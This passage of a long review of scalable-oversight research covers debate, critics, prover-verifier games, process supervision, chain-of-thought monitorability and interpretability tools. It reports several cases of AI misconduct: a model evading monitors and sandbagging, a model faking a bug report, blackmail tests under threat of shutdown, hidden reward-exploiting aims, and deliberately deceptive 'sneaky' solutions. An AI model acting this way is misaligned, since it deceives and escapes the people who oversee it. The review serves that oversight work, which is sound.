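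Newer models still raise false alarms. When Rahman and colleagues had GPT‑5.5 look for failures in long software runs, about four in ten of its warnings were wrong. That task is harder than CriticGPT's, which typically involved short programs and never required searching through several files.

McAleese and colleagues assume that better ratings will produce a better policy, but they did not test this by training one. They note that it might not, because a critic can correct some human biases while introducing new ones, and evaluators who all use the same critic may all make the same mistake. Evaluators who used to miss different bugs at random could end up reliably missing the bugs the critic misses, and training exploits reliable errors.

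### Summarising books piece by piece

Critiques don't help much if the evaluator has no time to look at the work at all. Someone rating summaries of a novel should have read it, but a developer may need thousands of ratings. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem during training by never asking anyone to judge a summary of a whole book against the book itself.

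Their software cut a book into passages short enough for a version of GPT-3 to read, and the model summarised each one. The software then joined the summaries in groups of roughly ten for the model to summarise again. This repeated until one summary remained. At every level, the model also saw earlier summaries from the same level, which gave it some idea of the story so far. People wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's summaries, and the researchers trained the model on both.

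The evaluator judged each summary only against the text the model had been given, which was a passage of the book at the lowest level and a set of summaries at higher levels. Wu and colleagues estimate that each rating would have cost over 50 times as much to collect from people who had read the entire book.

In the test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote a summary, and rated the model's summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and over 15% received a 5, scores that human summaries sometimes got. On average, though, the model's summaries were significantly worse than the human ones, and many read like a list of events.

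Whole-book summaries were also rated lower than the output of any separate step, as one would expect if errors accumulate. The longest books went through four rounds of summarising. If an important fact has a 90% chance of surviving each round, it has only a 66% chance of reaching the final summary. Training on all the levels did not fix this. A model trained only on the first group of passages and their combined summary did about as well as one trained on the whole process.

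### An error that is invisible at every step

Some errors in this process would remain even if every evaluator were perfect. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance. The passage the model saw lacked that context, so its summary said he had asked for her hand in marriage. An evaluator with the same passage could easily approve this. At the next level, an evaluator who sees that summary would be right to approve a combined summary that also mentions a marriage proposal.

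Omissions can be even harder to catch. A novel might have ten parts, each with six notable events and its own summary with room for three. In every part, one sister does the other some small unkindness, but it is only the fourth most important event, so all ten summaries leave it out and their evaluators correctly approve them. The evaluator of the final summary sees only those ten summaries, and correctly approves a summary that doesn't mention the unkindness either. Although all eleven judgements were sound, the final summary is useless, because anyone who had read the whole book would say it was about two sisters who come to hate each other.

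Wu and colleagues describe this as a possibly fundamental limit. They give similar cases, such as resentment that builds up through details too minor for any chapter summary, or a clue in a mystery whose importance becomes clear only later. A person who suspects an error can trace a statement down through the levels to the original text, which is an advantage over a summary written in one go. But this doesn't help when the summary has left something out, because there is no statement to trace.

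Books are unusually simple to split up, because a fixed rule can do it. For most tasks, a person or a model would have to decide which smaller questions to ask. To write a report on how to limit climate change, one might first ask which measures are most promising, then how well each one works. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes two research programmes built on this idea. In factored cognition, a person divides a difficult task into subtasks that each take a manageable time. Iterated amplification automates the process by training a model on the combined answers. A well-chosen question, such as "How do the sisters treat each other in this part?", would fix the summary of the novel, but somebody would have to think of asking it before knowing that it mattered.

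### The rules of debate

An opponent can also save the evaluator's time by choosing which part of an answer to examine. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two copies of an AI system to argue with each other. Both copies see a question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which copy gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser. After training, developers can use the opening answers without running the debate.

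In their example, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which is warmer, so he is ahead. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge would not have thought of the passport or the express service, but can follow each point once a debater has made it.

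A critique can be wrong, and the evaluator may not be able to tell. Debate also addresses this weakness, by giving the other side a reason to point out the error and the first side a reason to answer. Irving and colleagues expect honesty to be the best strategy if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They present this as a claim that needs testing, since it depends on the question, the debaters and the judge.

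The debaters may give the same answer, and can argue that a question is too hard to settle. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward that argument only when the debater shows that the uncertainty is justified. Otherwise, both sides could safely draw by claiming that nobody can know anything.

### How a short debate can settle a long question

The theoretical case for debate comes from computer science. Replace the human judge with a program, H, that can only do quick calculations. Working alone, H can answer only easy questions. If Alice can show it a solution, H can also answer the questions in NP, whose solutions are easy to check. If Bob can reply, the judge can settle questions of the form

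there is an argument x such that, for every reply y, H(question, x, y) = 1

where 1 means that H accepts Alice's claim. Alice wins only if her argument survives every reply Bob could make. Each additional round adds another "there is" or "for every". Irving and colleagues note that if the number of rounds can grow moderately with the size of the question, perfect play settles every problem in a class called PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

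Counting prime numbers shows how this works. There are 25 primes up to 100. Suppose Alice says there are 26, and the judge can do sums and test one number but has no time to test all of them. The rules require Alice to say how many primes are in each half. She might say 15 up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. The true figures are 15 and 10, so Bob challenges the upper half. Alice must now split that range, and again at least one of her figures has to be false. After about seven rounds, she must claim that a single number, perhaps 99, is prime. Bob wins when the judge divides 99 by 3 and finds that it isn't prime.

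The same method would take only about 40 rounds for all the numbers up to a trillion. The judge never needs to see the whole calculation, because if Alice's total is false, she must also make a false claim about some smaller range, and Bob can keep narrowing the range that contains the error. If Alice's total is correct, she can answer every challenge truthfully and Bob cannot win.

The theorem assumes perfect play by debaters with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, weakens that assumption. It describes debates in which the side with the correct answer has the higher expected reward even with only a fixed amount of computing time. The judge is still a program that follows every argument without error, so neither result shows how well a person would judge.

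Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to identify a digit from six of its pixels. With six pixels chosen at random, it was right 59.4% of the time. In the debate, two search programs had access to the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels until the judge had six. The program arguing for the correct digit won on 88.9% of the images, even though a win required beating all nine possible wrong digits.

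The dishonest program had to name its digit before the first pixel was revealed. When it could instead adapt its claim during the game, the honest program won only 74.4% of the time. Neither program could misreport a pixel, so everything the judge saw was true, though selectively chosen. Debaters who argue in ordinary language can make false statements.

### Human judges and hidden stories

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate with human debaters and judges, using difficult questions from the reading comprehension dataset QuALITY. In each debate, one of the two debaters had to defend a wrong answer. Only the debaters could read the story, but they could show the judge short extracts, which the software marked as genuine. Most of the debaters were students from New York University's debating team.

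The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. They intended consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, where evaluators can't tell true answers from false ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

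| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Human debaters or advisers | 84% correct | 74% correct |
| GPT-4 as debater or adviser | 78% correct | 80% correct |

Guessing would have given 50% accuracy, and flaws in the questions limited even a perfect judge to perhaps 92.5%. With human debaters, debates were about a third shorter than consultancies. The quotations showed judges only 3.5% of the story on average, so judges were not just using them to read the story.

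With human debaters, the difference between the two methods was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The researchers also introduced consultancy several months after the first debates, with a somewhat different group of participants, so the comparison was not perfectly controlled.

The results with GPT-4 seem to reflect how bad it was at deceiving judges. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for a wrong answer and 74% of the time when it argued for the correct one, whereas dishonest human advisers fooled judges 40% of the time. GPT-4 also repeated itself and offered much less evidence than people did. Michael and colleagues infer that as systems become more skilful, debate will get more accurate and consultancy less accurate. This inference rests on comparing one model with one group of students, and a better debater is also better at defending the wrong side.

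The judges' mistakes give the inference some support. In about half of the failed consultancies, a dishonest adviser withheld the evidence that would have settled the question. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater missed an available argument or piece of evidence that a more capable debater might have found. But in 38% of the failed debates the judge overlooked a clear argument, and in 25% the judge stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. There were only about 25 failed consultancies and 25 failed debates, and some had several causes.

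### When the judge can see everything

In the digit and story experiments, the judge lacked information that the debaters could reveal. Other evaluators have all the information but lack the skill to use it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, separated the two cases by testing debate on nine sets of questions. Some came with an article that only the debaters could read. Others, such as mathematics, logic and general science questions, had no hidden text. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and the judges were mostly weaker models.

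Debate beat consultancy on every kind of question. The more demanding comparison is with a judge who gets no help at all:

- With a hidden article, debate helped all the judges except the weakest. But every judge did better still when it could simply read the article.
- Without hidden text, debate helped GPT-3.5 a little. It made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro and made the weakest judge less accurate. It also hurt Gemini 1.5 Pro, which in this case was judging debaters no more capable than itself.

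So most of the measured benefit came from giving judges facts they had been denied. That is useful when an evaluator can't see what an agent did or has no time to read a long document. It is weaker evidence that debate can make up for a judge's lack of skill, which it should do in theory. Khan and colleagues had earlier found that debate beat consultancy on QuALITY, and that more persuasive debaters led judges to more accurate verdicts. Kenton and colleagues also found that stronger debaters improved accuracy, but the effect was smaller and less consistent when they looked beyond QuALITY.

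Debate may have worked less well because the judges were models trained to answer questions directly, and judging a debate is a less familiar task for them. Kenton and colleagues suggest that some training in judging might help. They also note that they used models trained to be honest, which may have made the dishonest side weaker than if the models had been trained to win.

### What the verdict would reward

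In ordinary use, a model argues for the answer it chooses rather than being assigned a wrong one, and the danger is that the judge accepts its mistakes. Kenton and colleagues examined this using only cases where the model argued for its own choice. On questions without hidden text, that choice was right 84% of the time.

With a single adviser, judges were about equally likely to accept the model's choice whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued for the other answer, they rejected a few more correct choices but many more incorrect ones. Here is an illustration with invented acceptance rates for 100 questions, of which the model gets 84 right:

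| | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts the model's choice when it is right | 90% | 80% |
| Judge accepts the model's choice when it is wrong | 90% | 40% |
| Judge's verdicts that are correct | 77% | 77% |
| Extra approval for being right | 0 points | 40 points |

The judge is equally accurate in both cases, so a test of accuracy would give no reason to prefer debate. But in training, debate rewards the model much more for being right than for being wrong. With a single adviser, the model gets the same approval either way, so it can increase its reward only by becoming more persuasive.

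This is an argument about incentives, and Kenton and colleagues did not train any debaters. As a rough substitute, they had the model write four versions of each argument and choose the most persuasive. This did not make judges more accurate, and three-round debates worked no better than one-round debates. They consider both results mildly discouraging. They also cite a 2023 progress report by Ansh Radhakrishnan of Anthropic, who trained debaters with reinforcement learning, along with a judge, and had promising results on QuALITY. But those results come from one set of questions about a text the judge can't see, which is narrow evidence for a training method because the results of debate vary so much from task to task.

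### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges in the story experiments had no reason to favour either answer, but Irving and colleagues worried about debates in which Alice opens with a false claim that the judge already believes. Bob's reply may then depend on facts that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested this with claims about COVID-19. The researchers recruited people who accepted the scientific consensus and people who were sceptical of it, and analysed 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Both groups judged the claims more accurately after a debate than after a consultancy, though the benefit was greater for those who accepted the consensus. In that group, people who were wrong both before and after a consultancy became 20.0% more confident in their mistaken judgements, compared with 9.9% for a debate.

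### When neither side can find the flaw

Bob won the argument about prime numbers because he could always tell which of Alice's figures was false. In 2020, Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and colleagues described what happens when he can't, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. Alice divides her claim into many smaller ones, exactly one of which is false, and finding it would take more computing than either of them could do.

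For example, suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is actually the product of two huge primes. She divides the possible factors up to its square root into 100 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. She must be wrong about one range. Bob can run a quick test which shows that the number is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal a factor, so he doesn't know which range she is wrong about. If he challenges one at random, there is a 99% chance that her claim about it is true and she wins.

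Alice doesn't need to know where the flaw is either, as long as her argument is complicated enough to hide it. The judge could adopt a rule that such arguments lose, but that would also reject honest arguments with 100 correct steps, which would look the same to the judge because Bob couldn't find a flaw in them either. Without the rule, the judge would accept some false arguments.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras propose a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into steps, but Bob, the estimator, now gives a probability that each step is true instead of having to name the faulty one. In the example, he can answer 99% for all 100 ranges. Alice can gain from this only by identifying a step where his estimate is wrong, and she can't tell the false step from the true ones any better than he can. Bob's 1% doubts about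 the 100 steps add up to 100%, which is enough to be consistent with his view that the conclusion is false, so he no longer loses just because the flaw is well hidden.

This protection can also defeat honest arguments. If the number really were prime, Bob could give the same estimates, and his doubts would again add up to enough to reject the conclusion. An honest prover therefore needs an argument that survives a little doubt about each step. Ten separate measurements that support the same conclusion might provide one, since the conclusion holds even if one of them is wrong, but a chain of 100 deductions does not, because a single error breaks it. The protection also relies on Alice knowing no more than Bob about where the flaw is. It deals with arguments that are too complicated for both debaters, but not with a prover who knows much more than the estimator.

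Bowkis and colleagues raise a further doubt about using debate or smaller questions to judge whether an AI system is safe. Neither method has a good way to combine pieces of evidence that may share a weakness. For example, if ten research papers all depend on one assumption, an evaluator could rightly approve each of them and still be far too confident in the conclusion. A debater could object that the papers are not independent, and might well be right. But the debate would then be about how strongly the ten sets of results are connected, and further rounds aren't certain to reduce that to a question as easy to check as 99 divided by 3.

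## Making the system's work and reasoning easier to check

Critics and debaters help people judge work that a system has already produced, but developers can also train the system to produce work that is easier to check. Rewarding correct answers may make the work harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained an OpenAI model on grade-school maths problems and rewarded it only for the right final answer. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. Their accuracy fell most on the problems where checking matters most, those the model could not solve reliably.

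### Training against a small checker

To keep solutions legible, meaning easy for a person to follow and check, Kirchner and colleagues trained a large model, the prover, against a much smaller one, the verifier. The prover writes solutions, and the verifier scores how convincing each one is. The prover's instructions give it either a helpful role, writing correct solutions that the verifier accepts, or a sneaky role, writing wrong ones that the verifier accepts. Training aims for a verifier that accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions (completeness) and rejects wrong solutions even when a prover wrote them to fool it (soundness).

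In each round, the researchers train a new verifier on right and wrong solutions, including those from earlier rounds, so that it learns to catch tricks that fooled earlier verifiers. They then train the prover against it. A confident tone no longer persuades the verifier once the sneaky prover has copied it, so the helpful prover needs something that a wrong solution can't easily imitate, such as steps a small model can follow.

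The reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for the same problem and role. Suppose the verifier gives four solutions the invented scores below, which average 0.5:

| Solution | Verifier's score | Score minus average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 3 | 2.5 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| Right | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Right | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
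| Wrong | −2 | −2.5 | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover gets its lowest reward for a persuasive wrong solution, which an ordinary reward model would favour. A correct solution that the verifier finds unconvincing also gets −1. The scheme avoids the awkward choice of λ in Christiano's reward for informative reports, but only because the researchers knew the right answer to every training problem.

Kirchner and colleagues then had 75 people judge solutions from different stages of training, again with 45 seconds per solution and no calculator or scratch paper. They discarded the results of four people who did no better than chance, and collected almost 16,000 judgements. People judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately over successive rounds of training. By the end, these solutions were as legible as those of the original model, and far more of them were correct. The researchers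 were surprised that training the prover to write for a small model, with no humans involved, had also made its solutions clearer to people.

The sneaky prover's errors became harder to spot. In one late example, two flatmates split the cost of paint for 1,150 square feet, and a $50 gallon covers 400. The solution adds up the areas correctly but gives 1,150 / 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounds up to four gallons instead of three and puts each flatmate's share at $100 instead of $75. In a pilot study, people's accuracy in judging such solutions fell over the rounds. It had only ten judges, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

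Such errors could help train critics, like the bugs that contractors planted to train CriticGPT. But the two provers are the same model with different instructions, so the training that makes its honest work clearer also teaches it to write subtle errors.

### The cost in accuracy

The helpful prover solved about 60% of problems, compared with about 80% for the model trained only for correct answers, according to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026). Researchers call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

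The size of the verifier also matters. Training went well when the verifier had been trained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the computing power used to train the prover. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced nonsense. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, perhaps because the prover could predict its mistakes too well. Kirchner and colleagues did not tune the settings for each size, so these limits are uncertain. If they hold, the method may fail when the gap between a system and its checker becomes too wide.

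Kirchner and colleagues suspected that their model lost accuracy partly because it had to work out the answer and justify it in the same text. They suggested that one model could solve the problem however worked best and another could rewrite the solution for a reader. Kim and Lee tried this with small open models. Their solver got 57.0% of grade-school problems right, and the translator that rewrote its solutions got 56.9%, because it kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. A model trained with Kirchner and colleagues' original method got only 22.3%.

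That comparison probably makes the new method look better than it is. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their version of the original game didn't let the prover reason before writing its proof, which may have made it less accurate. They also had no human judges, so the evidence that the translations are more legible is that they looked shorter and better organised.

A rewritten solution no longer shows how the system reached its answer. This is harmless in mathematics, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how it was found. But if an agent has deleted a customer's files, the evaluator may need to know the actual reason, and a well-written justification produced afterwards could be misleading.

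### Rewarding each step

Process supervision rewards each step of a model's reasoning, which lets developers avoid rewarding wrong arguments that reach the right answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared this with outcome supervision, which rewards only the final answer. Annotators read a model's solutions to grade-school problems alongside a reference solution and marked the first major mistake. The researchers also used human-written solutions as a form of process supervision, because these show the model which steps to take.

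In the three cases below, a reward model also helped choose the final solution from 96 attempts. The second column of figures covers only solutions with the right final answer. The two ends of each range are the results when both annotators had to agree on an error and when one annotator was enough.

| What the model learned from | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
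| Final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% | 2.1–22.8% |
| A reward model trained on final answers | 13.8% | 5.5% | 2.6–8.4% |
| Human solutions and step labels | 12.9% | 3.8% | 0.5–7.1% |

The models differ only moderately in their final answers but more in their reasoning. Out of 1,000 problems, the model in the first row would give about 103 right answers with faulty reasoning, and the one in the last row about 33. Someone who checked only the answers would approve all of these flawed solutions. The wide ranges show that annotators often disagreed about what counts as a mistake, even in grade-school maths.

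The reward model in the middle row was trained only on whether final answers were right. Surprisingly, its scores matched people's step labels better than they matched the correctness of those answers. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to their dataset.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) found a clearer advantage on harder problems. They collected 800,000 human labels for steps in 75,000 solutions to competition-style problems. To avoid wasting annotators' time on obvious errors, they mostly selected wrong solutions that the current reward model rated highly. In a later simulation, they estimated that this kind of selection made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient.

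The reward model trained on individual steps estimates the chance that each step is correct, then multiplies these chances to score the solution. Ten steps at 98% each give a score of 0.82. If one of those steps drops to 30%, the score falls to 0.25. Choosing the highest-scoring of many solutions gave the right answer to 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, this method reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for picking the most common answer.

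These two reward models had learned from different solutions, so comparing them directly wasn't a fair test. The researchers therefore used the large step-trained model in place of the annotators to label identical sets of solutions for smaller models. Step labels still gave better results, whatever the size of the set. But the researchers used the reward models only to choose between finished solutions and did not train the solver to earn step rewards, so the experiment doesn't show whether strong optimisation would produce steps that merely look correct.

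Human step labels are expensive, and later work has mostly tried to do without them. *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) lists several systems, including Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM, that estimate step labels by having a model randomly sample many ways to finish the same solution from a given point. If seven of eight attempts reach the correct answer from the end of step 3, but only one of eight does from the end of step 4, step 4 probably contains a mistake. This method requires knowing the final answer, and it measures whether a step leads to that answer rather than whether the step is sound, so a mistake that the model usually corrects later gets a good label.

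Other methods use a language model to check the steps. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) uses one to judge whether each step follows from the problem and the valid steps before it. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) applies a checker to questions about financial reports, verifying the arithmetic and the source of each citation while the system is in use, without access to the right answer. Scout, the small model that marks mistakes in agents' runs, applies step labels to actions as well as arguments. All of these methods replace the human reader with an AI grader, so the grader's blind spots matter in the same way as an evaluator's.

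### Does the chain of thought give the real reason?

An agent's trace lists what it did, and its chain of thought may explain why. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as how closely the stated steps match the reasoning the model actually used. Researchers can't easily observe that reasoning, so they look for behaviour that contradicts the chain of thought.

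One way to test whether a chain of thought gives the real cause of an answer is to add a hint to the question. Suppose a model consistently answers B, but consistently answers C when the question includes a remark that a professor favours C. The remark caused the switch, because nothing else changed. If the chain of thought gives only other reasons for C, it omits the real cause, even if every sentence in it is true. Another test is to ask pairs of questions that can't both be answered yes, such as whether river X is longer than river Y and whether Y is longer than X. A model that answers yes to both, with a different argument each time, has probably fitted the arguments to the answer.

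Researchers can also test a model's chain of thought by editing it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the chain of thought short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. If an inserted mistake doesn't affect the answer, the model may not have relied on that step. *Lie to Me* also cites a comparison in which reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, were substantially more faithful than other models. That comparison used only one type of hint on one set of questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* likewise found that reasoning models were more faithful, but not entirely so.

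An account of a model's reasoning only has to include enough for an evaluator to notice misconduct. Researchers call this monitorability. A chain of thought can reveal a theft even if it omits many details, but it can also seem faithful in every line while omitting the fact the evaluator needs to notice the theft.

A model's chain of thought is most useful as evidence when the model can't do the task without it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites evidence that models have to write out their reasoning to succeed at sufficiently difficult tasks. An agent planning a complicated, many-step fraud might therefore have to write down parts of the plan. A model can probably flatter a user without any written reasoning, so its chain of thought is weaker evidence of why it did so.

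### A fragile source of evidence

In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and other organisations described monitoring of this text as a "new and fragile opportunity" in the title of a joint paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). The opportunity is fragile because the text could become less revealing if training rewards change or if a new design lets models reason without words. For example, training a model against a monitor that reads its chain of thought can make the text less informative. This is why OpenAI's accidental grading of chains of thought mattered, even though nobody had meant to change them.

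*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes using an ordinary language model to judge whether a reader can follow a model's chain of thought and how much of the reasoning behind the answer it covers. Tracking these measurements would give developers some warning if monitorability declined.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT‑6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT‑5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. OpenAI calls the decrease "substantial" and says it affects most lengths of output, according to the system card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra also has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought. Forkast reports that OpenAI's measure of this control rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra.

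When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid messages inside innocent-looking text, and infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. It also stresses that this evidence comes mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol.

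Better behaviour doesn't necessarily make up for weaker monitoring. Suppose an older model misbehaves in 10 of 10,000 tasks and a monitor catches nine of them. A newer model misbehaves in five, but the monitor catches only three. Undetected cases have doubled from one to two.

Lower monitorability can also distort comparisons between models. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The company's internal monitoring reads chains of thought. If a similar monitor produced these flags, Astra may have received fewer partly because its chains of thought revealed less of its misbehaviour.

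The cause of the decline is unclear. Astra uses a looped design, which passes information through the same layers several times, letting the model do more work before it writes anything. Forkast links this design to the less legible reasoning. The experts interviewed by Fortune (2026) feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. They did not necessarily think it had made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Korbak's co-authors, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, another co-author, to lead work on an industry-wide standard. OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods that do not depend on the chain of thought.

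### Reading a decision from inside the model

Researchers can examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it works. A probe trained on these numbers takes little compute to run, but it can test for only one concept that researchers chose in advance. It may also detect information in the activations that the model doesn't use. It can fail outright, as the probe did on the misleading programs in the experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues.

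In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a more open-ended tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later, whether or not the model ever says them. To build it, the researchers measure how a small change in the activations at one layer would change those at the model's final layer. Averaging this effect over 1,000 prompts gives a matrix J for the layer. For any activation h, the score of each word is then

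word scores = W × norm(J × h)

where norm rescales the result and W is the matrix the model itself uses to turn its final activations into words. The averaging removes effects that are specific to one context.

In one example, a user says they took Tylenol and the pain is gone. If the dose was 8,000 mg, a dangerous amount, the lens shows "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" while the model is still processing the sentence. If it was 1,000 mg, the lens shows "safe" and "safely".

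This can help evaluators tell whether an error was an honest mistake, which they often can't do from the finished work alone. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 looked for a bug in some software, failed to find one, and decided to insert a bug and report it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" when the model changed course and "fake" as it wrote that it would add something, before its text contained any word related to deception. An evaluator who saw only the final report might have thought the bug was already in the software.

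### When the evidence changed a judgement

In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an office assistant with access to a company's emails. It learned that an executive planned to shut it down that day and was having an affair. The researchers ran six versions of this scenario 30 times each, and the model never attempted blackmail. If the runs were independent, zero out of 180 would suggest a true blackmail rate below about 1.7%. An evaluator might reasonably conclude that the model was safe in this respect.

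The lens, however, showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" early in the scenario. In 71% of runs, the model also wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test, so evaluators already had grounds for suspicion. But they couldn't tell whether this belief affected its behaviour. To find out, Gurnee and colleagues removed the parts of the activations that corresponded to about 30 such words. The model then called the scenario a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 (7%).

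The original result therefore described how the model behaves when it suspects a test, which is a poor guide to how it behaves otherwise. In the other 167 runs it still did not resort to blackmail, usually for ethical reasons, so its good behaviour did not depend entirely on suspecting a test. The 7% figure does not predict how often the model would resort to blackmail in real use, because the scenario was designed to tempt it and removing part of a model's activations may disturb it in other ways.

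### How researchers validate such readings

A list of suggestive words proves little by itself, because people can invent an explanation that fits it. If removing a concept changes the model's behaviour, as in the blackmail test, that is stronger evidence that the model was using the concept.

Researchers can also test the lens on a model whose hidden aim they already know. Gurnee and colleagues used a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models and to conceal this aim. For instance, it added chocolate to recipes. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words even for unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". They never appeared for a comparison model without the hidden aim. The logit lens, an older and simpler tool, showed neither word.

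The researchers knew which words to look for, though. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among ordinary terms such as "chat", "assistant" and "prompt", and an auditor who didn't know the secret might have overlooked them.

A second model had learned to cheat on programming tasks. When it started to answer ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words such as "fraud" and "secretly", which almost never appeared for a normal model. But many of these words already appeared after the model was trained on documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat on a large share of tasks. The words may therefore reflect a disposition to cheat, or partly just a focus on the subject, and they don't establish that a particular piece of code is dishonest.

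Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens to test a way of making reports more honest. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical principles that fitted the situation. They then had the model summarise work in which an agent had invented a software bug, this time without asking it to reflect. After the training, the model admitted the invention more often, and its average dishonesty score, graded by an AI model on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers removed the ethical concepts that the training had strengthened, the score rose to 0.22, which suggests that those concepts caused most of the improvement.

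### What the readings leave out

The lens lists separate words without showing how they relate. "Fake" and "fraud" appeared when Claude Opus 4.6 passed off another AI agent's approval as a human's. The same words appeared when Claude Opus 4.5 read false search results that an auditor had planted, where they seem to mean that the model had recognised someone else's deception. An evaluator who saw only the words could not tell whether the model was deceiving someone or had noticed an attempt to deceive it.

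The lens can also miss things. It names only concepts that are a single unit in the model's vocabulary, so "prompt injection" appears as two words. Some readings make no sense to the researchers. Anthropic explains in its summary of the research that most of what a language model does, such as recalling simple facts, doesn't involve the representations the lens reads. Gurnee and colleagues warn that misbehaviour might also bypass these representations if the model has practised it enough. A reading with no suspicious words is therefore weak evidence that a decision was honest.

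Nobody has yet measured how often the lens raises false alarms about single decisions, which matters a great deal if misconduct is rare. Suppose 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions are deceptive, and an alarm based on the lens flags 80% of those and 1% of the honest ones. It would flag eight deceptive actions and about 100 honest ones, so only about 7% of the alarms would be correct. Evaluators could use such alarms to decide which actions to investigate, but if they rated actions on the alarms alone, they would mostly punish honest work.

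## Do people judge better with AI help?

Critiques, debates and readings of a model's internals give an evaluator more information. It is hard to test whether this information helps the evaluator judge better, because people most need help on tasks where nobody is sure of the right answer.

Cotra proposed a way around this, called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task that experts do well and give it to non-experts, with an AI model to help them. The model knows more than the non-experts but is less reliable than the experts, hence the name. The non-experts can't see the experts' answers, so they are in the position experts would be in with a more capable model. The researchers use those answers to score the non-experts' judgements.

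Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, distinguish augmentation from synergy. Augmentation means that people with AI help score higher than the same people without it. Synergy means that they score higher than either the people or the AI alone. If people score 60% alone, the model 75% and the two together 70%, the help has produced augmentation but not synergy. A developer who only wanted accurate labels would do better to use the model alone. But a developer who wants to know whether to trust the model can't simply accept its answers, because that would assume the model can be trusted.

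### An early success

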